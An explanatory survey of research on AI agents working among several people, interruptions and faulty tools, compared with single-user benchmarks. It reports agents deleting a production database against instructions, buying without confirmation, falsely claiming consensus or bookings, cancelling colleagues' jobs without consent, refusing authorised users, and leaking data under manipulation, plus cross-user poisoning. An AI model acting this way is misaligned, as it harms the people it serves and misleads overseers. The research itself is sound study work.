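# How AI agents behave among several people, interruptions and noise, compared with controlled single-user tests

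## What a controlled single-user test measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as searching a database, sending an email or paying a bill, as well as write text. Developers and researchers measure agents mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can score. In a typical benchmark, the agent works for one person, who wants one thing, in a simulated environment where nothing happens until the agent acts. In real use, agents often face group chats whose members disagree, tasks that someone changes halfway, payment services that go down, and public accounts that anyone can write to. A high benchmark score therefore does not guarantee good behaviour in these conditions.

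### The loop and the harness

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. Each pass through the loop has three steps.

1. Reading: the harness puts together the instructions, the list of tools, the conversation so far and any new messages, and passes all of it to the model as text.
2. Acting: the model writes either a message to a person or a tool call, a structured line such as `search_menu(dish="pad thai")`.
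3. Observing: the harness runs the call and adds the result, or an error, to the text for the next pass.

The loop ends when the model sends a closing message or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of web tasks on copies of shopping, forum and coding sites, formally defines the loop between agent and environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the user's intent, the current observation, and earlier actions and observations. A transition function then maps the current state and that action to a new state, which yields the next observation. In WebArena this function is deterministic and has no other inputs, so only the agent's actions change the state. Other people, late messages and broken tools either add inputs to the function or distort what the agent observes.

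A test score reflects the model and the harness together, because the harness controls what the model reads and when. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agent evaluation the same way in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

### A standard test, step by step

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In its telecom part, the agent plays a support worker at a phone company. It has a policy document with the procedures to follow and 13 tools that read or change customer records. The simulated user is a second language model. It has written instructions about who it is and what has gone wrong, and 30 tools that operate a mock phone.

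A task begins when a set-up function breaks something, for instance by switching the phone to airplane mode. The simulated user complains that mobile data does not work. The agent can look up the account but cannot operate the phone, so it has to talk the user through checking the status bar and changing the setting. Only the agent or the user acts in each turn. Assertion functions then check the final state, such as whether the phone has service, and the telecom tasks are scored only on these checks. Harder tasks combine several faults. A program combined 15 groups of small faults into 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

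The method comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark in which the user could only talk. A hidden instruction gives the simulated customer an identity, a goal and enough preferences that the shop's policy allows exactly one outcome. A program then checks that the final database matches the correct one and that the agent's messages contain the required figures. This replaces slow and disputable human judgement, but somebody has to remove every ambiguity beforehand. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

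Answer keys can also contain errors. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only the other 26. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a policy loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer. The current version of the benchmark, introduced in Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement, includes corrections from outside users.

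### Success rate and consistency

The success rate is the share of attempts that pass, averaged over tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 34% on the telecom tasks in mid-2025. By spring 2026, the best text models scored about 85% on τ-bench tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-voice* page.

An average of 85% could mean that the agent always fails the same 15% of tasks, or that it fails any task now and then. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all of *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If *c* out of *n* attempts at a task pass, the estimate for that task is

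$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Its counterpart, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three times in a row.

In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, the model Kimi-K3 passed 73.8% of attempts. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three tries and 58.8% all three times. If every task had carried the same 74% chance, it would have solved only about 40% all three times. The actual share was higher because the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. The model never solved about 12% of the tasks, and it solved another 29% on some tries but not others. For tasks in that 29%, one success predicts little about the next attempt, which makes it hard to decide whether to delegate them.

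Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs the agent passed. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two years of releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Because results varied even when the task and conditions stayed the same, an agent that fails once in a chat with eight people may have failed for reasons unrelated to them. A fair comparison needs repeated runs of both the single-user test and the group chat.

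### How good a stand-in is the simulated user?

The simulated user makes these tests cheap and repeatable, but it is also the part most likely to mislead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%. The simulators were wordier and more polite, and gave more information at once. Short turns made up 29% of the people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's. *UserProxyBench* (2026) documents a simulated customer that gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task is meant to test.

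Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the error. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

Better simulators would help, but researchers need a reliable way to identify them. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as a changed goal or a readiness to approve broken work. Three existing sets of quality checks each caught five or six of the ten. Their own set caught all ten, though they designed it after seeing those gaps. The same difficulty in detecting faults applies to any group experiment in which models play the other participants.

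### What the test takes for granted

A controlled single-user test in this style rests on six assumptions.

A controlled single-user test has one principal, meaning one person whose instructions and interests the agent should serve. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption to the format of training data, which has a single role for "the user". When three people write to an agent, the harness usually puts all their messages in that one role, with each sender's name in front.

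The request is complete. A simulated customer may reveal details bit by bit, but the instruction behind it settles what the right result is.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the curated instructions and stable tools of most benchmarks with logs of real use, in which tools fail or return incomplete or false content. Irrelevant, faulty or contradictory input counts as noise if the task can still be solved.

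Meta Superintelligence Labs notes in *ARE* (2025) that τ-bench pauses the environment while the agent is working. Such an environment is synchronous. In an asynchronous environment, the clock keeps running and events keep happening while the agent thinks, as in Gaia2, the benchmark that accompanies the same paper. Vending-Bench, a simulated shop, covers long stretches of time, but its clock moves only when the agent acts.

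Finally, the test has no hostile party or audience. The τ²-bench user can be difficult (one persona is a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms), but no third person can write to the agent.

WebArena uses its own copies of websites because live sites change their content and block automated visitors, which makes comparisons between agents tested months apart unreliable. Controlled conditions also help researchers identify why an agent failed, which they can't do when everything varies at once.

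### One lunch order, twice

In an invented example, Mara asks an agent for a pad thai without peanuts from the restaurant on Mill Street, delivered to reception at 12:30, for at most $15. The agent searches the menu, places the order with a note about peanuts, pays $13.50, reads the confirmation and tells Mara the order is confirmed. A checking program would look for one order with the right dish, note, address and total. All six assumptions hold, and a current agent should be able to do this easily.

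Now Mara adds the agent to a group chat and asks it to order for a team of eight, with a cap of $120.

At the reading step of its loop, the agent receives the eight colleagues' messages as a block of text with names in it. Two of them want a different restaurant. Tom writes that nobody will mind going a bit over the cap. Only Mara can raise the cap, but the agent has no rule for giving Mara's message more weight than Tom's unless the harness or the instructions supply one. Without such a rule, Yang and colleagues suggest, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively or most often.

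At 11:52 Priya drops out. Her message is an interruption, meaning a message that reaches the agent during a task and affects what it should do. It arrives between two steps, and the harness in *ARE* inserts new notifications at the start of each step. If the message instead arrived while the model was writing the order, the agent would buy eight meals based on information that was accurate a few seconds earlier. A harness that held messages back until the end of the task would cause this mistake more often.

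The payment tool times out at the observing step, so the agent doesn't know whether the restaurant took the money. If the agent tries again, it may buy sixteen meals, and if it gives up, there may be none. The sensible move is to look up the order first, which the agent never had to do in the clean version.

Then "Sam from facilities", whom nobody knows, writes that deliveries now go to the side entrance on Cole Street. Sam's message comes through the same channel as the colleagues' messages, and the model receives it as one more line with a name in front. An audience's reactions and requests for updates would also come through that channel.

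The task also no longer has the single correct end state that τ-bench's checking program relies on. If the kitchen had already started cooking when Priya wrote, reasonable people could disagree about whether the right result is seven meals or eight.

### Spamming, freezing and the wrong signal

Three failures matter most once these conditions change.

Spamming is sending many messages or taking many actions that the recipients did not want or that serve no purpose. For example, an agent is spamming if it asks all eight colleagues for their lunch choice six times in ten minutes.

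An agent freezes when it fails to act, or stops acting, even though action is possible and needed. For example, it might say "I'll hold the order until everyone has confirmed" when seven people have answered and the kitchen is about to close. Waiting for Mara to approve a higher cap would not count as freezing, because the agent has no authority to go ahead without her approval.

Pursuing the wrong signal means following a measure or cue, such as speed, approval or message count, instead of the goal. For example, an agent might report "Ordered in 90 seconds, and five thumbs-up already!" about a meal that contains peanuts.

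Controlled single-user tests rarely reveal these failures. In the τ²-bench telecom tasks, a dozen pointless messages don't lower the score as long as the phone works at the end. An agent is unlikely to freeze when turns alternate and a patient user always replies, and if it does, the score doesn't distinguish freezing from other failures. Checking the database guards against one wrong signal, the agent's false claim of success, as in Anthropic's example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. But the check doesn't always match what users want. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Faulty answer keys probably explain some of that mismatch.

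### Three arrangements and three kinds of evidence

"Several people" can mean different things for an agent. One agent may serve a whole group, as in the lunch chat. Yang and colleagues describe this as choosing the action that maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within rules about who outranks whom and who may see what. Someone outside the model has to supply the weights. Researchers call such an agent a coordinator when they compare it with a team of personal agents.

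Alternatively, each person has their own agent. Each agent then has a clear principal but knows only that person's side, and eight agents must agree on one restaurant by writing to each other. An agent open to the public, such as a lunch bot on a social network, may have its operator as its only principal, while nearly everyone who writes to it is a stranger with no right to give it orders.

A controlled experiment changes one condition and holds the rest fixed, so it can show what caused a difference in results. Barres and colleagues ran their telecom tasks with and without a user, and success fell by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini when the agent had to work through a user. The drop can't be attributed to the user alone, because the agent without a user also received a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools itself.

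In a live trial, researchers watch agents operate among real people and working tools for a limited time. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. However, live trials usually lack a matched comparison, and researchers cannot reliably estimate failure rates from a few agents over a few weeks.

Public deployment shows how agents behave when the money and data are real. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such incidents show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but they seldom show how often it happens, because uneventful runs go unreported.

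## Experiments in which one agent serves several people

In the group version of the lunch order, one agent serves eight colleagues who want different things. Experiments on such agents have tested whether they follow the right person's instructions, keep one person's information from another, remember who said what, and speak at a useful moment. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies a different case, in which an agent bargains with a vendor for one person, so it talks to two parties but serves only one.

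### A proposed cause in how models learn

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The "system" role usually marks the developer's standing instructions, "user" marks the person's messages and "assistant" marks the model's replies. In a group chat, every person's messages have the same "user" role.

Yang and colleagues argue that training, too, treats everyone as a single user. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate one good reply to each conversation. Later, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that fits their choices. Its training maximises the average of

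$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where *x* is the conversation, *y*⁺ is the reply people preferred, *y*⁻ is the other reply, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The chat model then learns to write replies that score highly. The score measures how good a reply is, but not for whom. If Mara prefers one reply and Tom prefers the other, *r* can record only an overall winner.

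This explanation is plausible but untested. Yang and colleagues compared finished models and did not train one with separate user roles, so their experiments can reveal failures but cannot show that the format causes them.

### What the agent should aim for when wishes differ

Yang and colleagues would have the agent choose the permitted action with the highest weighted sum of utilities. In symbols, that action is

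$$a_{\text{best}} = \underset{a \in \mathcal{F}}{\arg\max}\ \big[\, w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a) \,\big].$$

- *a* is an action, such as a reply or a tool call.
- ℱ is the set of actions that the rules on authority and access permit, given the information that the group shares.
- *N* is the number of users, numbered from 1.
- *U*₁ is the first user's utility: how well the action serves that person's goals, preferences and privacy. It depends on the person's role and on what they have told the agent in private.
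- *w*₁ is the weight of the first user's utility, and the other users' weights and utilities follow the same pattern.

Suppose the agent is ordering for Mara and Tom. Mara's $120 cap is an instruction, while her fondness for the Mill Street restaurant is only a preference. The utilities below are invented.

| Order | Cost | Mara's utility | Tom's utility | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
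|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | $112 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Noodle bar, full menu | $131 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Noodle bar, set lunch | $118 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

With equal weights and no rules, the agent would choose the full menu. The cap rules that out because Tom may not override Mara, and the set lunch then has the highest sum. If Mara's wishes count four times as much as Tom's, the agent would choose Mill Street. If Mara has privately told the agent that the cap is low because of a budget cut nobody else knows about, telling Tom the reason is outside ℱ, however much he wants to know.

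Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests only part of this problem because it fixes the weights and rules in advance. It measures whether an agent obeys a stated policy, not how well it balances preferences that no rule covers.

### How Muses-Bench works

Muses-Bench tests 26 models on three tasks set in a company. A program generates the employees, each with a job, a temperament and an authority level from 1 (an intern) to 10 (a top executive).

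**Conflicting instructions.** Between 2 and 10 employees send the agent requests in a single batch. The prompt gives each person's authority and says that the higher authority wins a conflict. In 304 scenarios, the agent lists the requests it accepts. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\text{accepted} \cap \text{valid}|}{|\text{accepted}| + |\text{valid}|},$$

where the valid requests are the ones it should have accepted. If four requests are valid and the agent accepts five, including three of the valid ones, *F*₁ is 6/9, or 0.67. In another 1,298 scenarios, the agent has to carry out the requests, and a program checks simple constraints such as a word limit. Execution accuracy is the share of constraints that the agent meets.

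**Guarding private data.** The agent controls a confidential record, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Some unauthorised users ask for it directly, while others falsely claim to have permission, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score is 1 minus the share of unauthorised users who obtain confidential information. The utility score is the share of authorised users who receive what they asked for. An agent that refused everyone would score 100% on privacy and 0% on utility.

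To schedule a meeting, the agent has to find a time that suits every required participant. People state their availability at the start in half of the 216 scenarios, while in the rest the agent has to ask for some of it.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays the employees in the privacy and meeting tasks. Paid human raters reviewed 60 sample cases and judged the scenario plausible in about 81% of their ratings. The table gives percentage results for seven of the models, taken from the latest version of the paper.

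| Model | Selection *F*₁ | Execution accuracy | Privacy | Utility | Meeting success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
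| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked a secret, but it failed to give authorised users their data about 40% of the time, which is a form of freezing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all the authorised users but leaked secrets to many unauthorised ones. GPT-5.2, like GPT-5.6 Sol, did too little. Its selection score was low because it accepted only 46% of the requests it should have accepted.

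Longer conversations weakened privacy for several models. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. A test with a single question would have missed most of its leaks. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100% throughout.

### Did the other people cause the failures?

A task that is hard for an agent in a group might be just as hard with one person. To check whether the group caused low scores, Yang and colleagues reran parts of the benchmark with a single speaker, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B.

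The meeting task shows the clearest effect. When one organiser answered from everyone's calendars instead of the group, with the same participants and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. For example, when people stated their availability at the start, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63% with the group to 94% with the organiser. As the number of participants grew from 2 to 20, success fell and conversations took more turns.

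Some of that difference may come from the simulated employees. An organiser who reads from calendars doesn't haggle or give muddled answers. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3 to simulate the employees, meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the agent and on how much people disclosed at the start.

In one failed attempt to schedule a meeting, Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Four agreed, but Rupert replied that he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 because of system maintenance. The agent still announced a consensus on 10:30, told Rupert that the time worked for him too, and closed the task.

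On the privacy task, the effect of having other people present depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell 20 points over the conversation when other people were present and 7 points when it was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 never leaked in a group but leaked in 32% of episodes when it was alone with the attacker. It also served 99.5% of authorised users one to one, compared with 60% in a group. A single-user privacy test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is in a group.

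Nearly all the models carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 94% to 87%. But the two stronger models dropped by about as much in the single-speaker comparison, where the agent saw only one person's request at a time. This weakens the evidence that other people cause the errors.

| Model | Group, requests agree | Group, requests conflict | One person, from the agreeing scenarios | One person, from the conflicting scenarios |
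|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 73.6 | 87.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 49.7 | 61.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.2 |

The requests in the conflicting scenarios were probably harder for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 even without the conflict. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B scored 6 and 11 points higher once the other people's requests were removed, so the conflict itself seems to have hurt these weaker models.

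The benchmark also makes authority easier to recognise by stating it as a number in the prompt. Three of the four models followed the numbers even when an intern outranked a director. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7 points lower in that version, which suggests that it partly relied on job titles. Few real groups give an agent such a ranking, and agents in live use have obeyed people other than their owner.

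In *Murmur*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) varied the number of tasks instead of the number of people on one task, with separate groups of simulated users working with the same agent at the same time. GPT-4.1's success rate per task held up with three or four tasks at once. With five, it fell, and the agent made more tool calls per task. They also demonstrated cross-user poisoning, in which one participant's ordinary-looking message changes what the agent later does for other people.

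### Remembering who said what

An agent in a busy workplace channel can't reread every old message before it answers. It relies on a memory system, software that stores messages or notes about them and retrieves those that seem relevant to a question. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such systems work for groups.

GPT-5 wrote about 120,000 messages between employees in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. A program first chose who would write to whom and about which project, and planned disagreements and reversed decisions. Each test question comes from a particular employee, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. A software engineer who asks about a "token" may mean a login credential, while a colleague who works on language models means a piece of text.

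The questions are of six kinds: links between distant messages, changed decisions, ambiguous terms, references to "me" and "my", dates, and facts that nobody mentioned. The best system, Hindsight, answered 46.0% correctly. BM25, a keyword search method with no language model, scored 43.2% and beat the other four memory systems built for agents. No system scored above 28% on changed decisions. Mem0 scored 5% on those questions because it stored new statements alongside the outdated ones. Scores were highest, at 67% to 83% for most systems, on questions about facts that nobody mentioned, where the right response was that the conversation did not contain the answer.

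Most errors happened during retrieval, before the answering model began reasoning. On questions that had an answer, the systems failed to retrieve the necessary message 41% to 79% of the time, and retrieved it but answered wrongly 7% to 24% of the time. Ambiguous terms were the exception, because they caused errors even when the right message was available.

The scores are low partly because Yang, Lai and colleagues kept only questions that a basic retrieval system had failed to answer. They also had no matching set of questions about one-to-one chats, so the results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the group. The keyword search, BM25, searched the original messages, whereas the memory systems relied on notes written by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. If a better model had written the notes, the memory systems might have outperformed keyword search.

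None of the question types tests whether an agent knows who was present when someone said something. In the lunch chat, an agent would need to know this to realise that a colleague who joined at noon had missed Priya's message at 11:52.

### Speaking and staying silent

In a single-user test, the agent can safely answer every message. In a group, people mostly write to each other, so an agent that answers every message is spamming, and one that waits too long to be invited may end up doing nothing.

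*GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MUIR, a dataset for testing whether a model can choose when to speak in a group chat and what to contribute. Thirty volunteers collected messages from nearly 50 real group chats, with the members' consent. The researchers cut the messages into 2,500 segments, and GPT-4o marked where an assistant should step in and why. Three people then checked and corrected the 500 test segments. The tested model has to choose between staying silent and five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or offering emotional support.

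| Model or baseline | Right reason for speaking | Right choice between speaking and silence |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 88.6% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on MUIR | 78.6% | 83.4% |
| Random guess | 17.2% | 59.3% |

GPT-4o was almost as good as people at recognising what kind of help a group needed, but no better than chance at deciding when to give it. A small model trained on 2,000 examples came close to the human evaluators on timing.

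However, Shen and colleagues deliberately favoured speaking when they labelled the segments, so that an assistant would miss few opportunities. They suggest that the large models scored badly because they spoke less often than the labels called for. A model therefore loses points for staying quiet where the labels favour speaking, even if real users would have preferred silence. The trained models may have learned the labellers' preference for speaking more than a general sense of when to speak.

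A 30-person trial of GroupGPT gives better evidence. GroupGPT uses the small trained model to decide when to speak and GPT-4o only to write the message. Participants rated its timing 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.11 for a version without the small model. Their usefulness ratings were nearly the same, at 4.61 and 4.54, so a test of message content alone would have missed the difference in timing.

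Training can also make a model speak too rarely. *When2Speak* (2026), another dataset on turn-taking, reports results for four fine-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They interrupted wrongly less than 1% of the time, so they would have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted only unwanted messages, but they missed 74% to 79% of the turns on which they should have spoken.

In *ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how an AI mediator's interventions affect a group. They had Claude Sonnet 4 play the negotiators in six exercises from Harvard Law School's teaching materials. The mediator followed the talks and could speak at any turn. A generic version had simple prompts about when and how to step in. A "social" version first looked for misunderstandings, anger, poor reasoning and breakdowns in communication, and spoke if the problem seemed urgent enough.

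GPT-4.1 estimated each negotiator's position from their messages and scored how much each pair agreed. Human judges confirmed the direction of its comparisons 91% of the time. The main measure is the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. The table gives this gain in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations.

| Negotiators' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
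|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator added about 4 points compared with no mediator, both when negotiators were accommodating and when they were competing. Its lead over the generic mediator was largest when they were competing. When negotiators preferred to settle the easy topics first, both mediators reduced the gain, and the one that responded faster reduced it more. Each figure is based on only 30 conversations, so differences of three or four points could be due to chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that stepping in sooner is always better.

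A comparison of models on one of the exercises also indicates that response speed is the wrong goal for an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 was the quickest to step in after agreement dropped and produced a gain of 4.7 points, while o4-mini was the slowest and produced a gain of 9.3 points.

### Would better labels and permissions be enough?

Clearer speaker labels seem to help little on their own. Muses-Bench marks speakers in three ways ("Mara says", a name with a colon, and formal tags around each message), and the choice made little difference to privacy or utility. Yang and colleagues then gave the models a verified list of identities, roles and authority levels, and a procedure for settling conflicts. Execution accuracy rose by 7 points for Qwen3-30B, fell by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not clearly change for GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o-mini.

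The order of messages may override a label. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed while changing the order, role and label. When two conflicting lines were in the same message and a model followed one of them, it chose the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines came in separate messages, it chose the first only 23% to 63% of the time. The instructions came from sources such as a user and a saved note, not from several colleagues. But a harness that puts a whole group chat into one message can also put conflicting instructions together, so the agent could favor whoever wrote first.

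Stating priorities explicitly helped the larger models more. Qwen3.5-27B followed numbered priorities 94% of the time, while the smallest Qwen models did so about half the time. Models mentioned the conflict in at most 2.9% of their replies to a conflicting pair. In a group, asking who should decide would often prevent the mistake.

Permissions work better when the harness enforces them. The harness in *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) looks up what each user may see before it calls the model. It then works out whose goals take precedence and has a separate model call write each person's reply, using only the information that person may see. A program then blocks any reply that contains a secret its recipient may not see. With four models on Muses-Bench, the harness preserved privacy under every type of attack. It also raised utility by 28 to 39 points over the standard setup and instruction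 accuracy by up to 49 points.

This approach largely turns the group task back into a set of single-user tasks. That suits private data, where the rules can be written in advance. But the final check searches for listed pieces of text, much as the benchmark's privacy score does, so a reply that described a salary as "just under six figures" might pass both. Fan and colleagues tested their harness on the instruction and privacy tasks but not on meetings, where the agent has to combine what several people tell it.

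*SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) describes a memory system that stores original messages, linked to their speakers, and separate notes about each person and the group. Both kinds of record improved its answers. The system depends on an accurate member list and correct names on messages, and it still has difficulty with nicknames, people joining or leaving, and working out who a message was meant for.

Some failures probably do require training. The MUIR results show that training on a few thousand examples can change when a model speaks. Training models on whose instructions take priority may also help. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to put system and developer messages above user messages. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, these models followed the operator's instruction in most of the conflicts where they acted, even though a later message contradicted it. The Qwen models did so less than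 half the time. The two families differ in many other ways, so this only suggests that the training helped.

In *Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues suggest training agents on the ProMediate measures. Rewarding an agent for rising agreement could also be a wrong signal, because the agent could learn to press people into agreeing. A reward with a separate score for each person would more directly test the explanation Yang and colleagues propose, but none of these experiments has tried one.

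## Experiments in which each person has their own agent

If each of the eight colleagues in the lunch chat had their own agent, the eight agents would have to agree on an order that a single agent could decide alone.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much this division worsens results by varying the number of agents while keeping the people and their wishes the same. Muses-Bench instead used a single agent throughout and varied the people it heard from.

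### The same requests, with one agent or many

They compared three main arrangements:

- A coordinator serves every user and reads all their requests together.
- In a silent team, each user has an agent, but the agents cannot message each other.
- In a communicating team, each user has an agent, and the agents can message each other.

The experiment covered 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement, and up to five models. In every scenario, people's wishes compete for something scarce, though sensible compromises exist. Current models can handle each request on its own, so most failures should come from coordination. The scenarios belong to four simulated environments:

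- **Shared budget** (25 scenarios): agents for 4, 8 or 16 researchers run overnight computing jobs on one allowance that is too small for all of them.
- **Release queue** (3 scenarios): four developers' agents each try to get a software fix tested and merged before a deadline, with too few test machines.
- **Clinic** (24 scenarios): agents for 17 to 52 callers book appointments in a full calendar, and some of the callers need to be seen that day.
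- **Group order or booking** (25 scenarios): personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people arrange one meal, restaurant table or trip.

All the scenarios except the release-queue ones form a benchmark called MAMUBench. The table compares coordinators with communicating teams for two Claude models. The budget and queue figures are the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible value. The clinic figure is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The group-order figure is the percentage of runs in which the final order respected a particular person's request.

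| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group order or booking | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The teams did worse in every row, but for different reasons in each environment.

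### A budget that nobody manages

In one of the budget scenarios, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa have 92 jobs that start automatically in the evening. The jobs need 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model writes, but the shared budget is only 100 million. Nadia's results will decide whether a product launches. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, and the later ones matter less than the first few. Omar's jobs are routine checks, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. Any agent can pause or cancel any job, including other people's.

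If every agent leaves the jobs alone, the whole budget is wasted. At their planned speeds, the jobs use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after a little over five hours. Most of the jobs need fifteen hours, and only finished jobs count. Pausing Omar's and Rosa's jobs and half of Viktor's would leave 99 million tokens of work, which fits the budget, but somebody has to pause them early in the night.

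Silent teams rarely did, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Teams that could send messages reached 30% and 12%, still less than half of what the coordinators achieved.

Larger teams were also less active. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in four-agent teams took at least one action that could change a job, compared with 10% in sixteen-agent teams. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In 96% of the sixteen-agent runs with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent tried to change anything during the last third of the night.

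Not all of this inactivity is freezing, since Nadia's agent could reasonably leave her jobs running if the other agents made room for them. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so their size may not explain the whole drop. Still, teams where fewer agents acted tended to score lower. In a regression over all the runs, spending on jobs that never finished was the factor most strongly associated with the low scores of large teams.

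Some models failed in the opposite way. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the takeovers freed part of the budget. A developer who looked only at the group's score would therefore prefer agents that cancel a colleague's work without asking.

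Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version beat the team without a lead, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead had an explicit rule to rank jobs by value, the team outperformed the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were sixteen.

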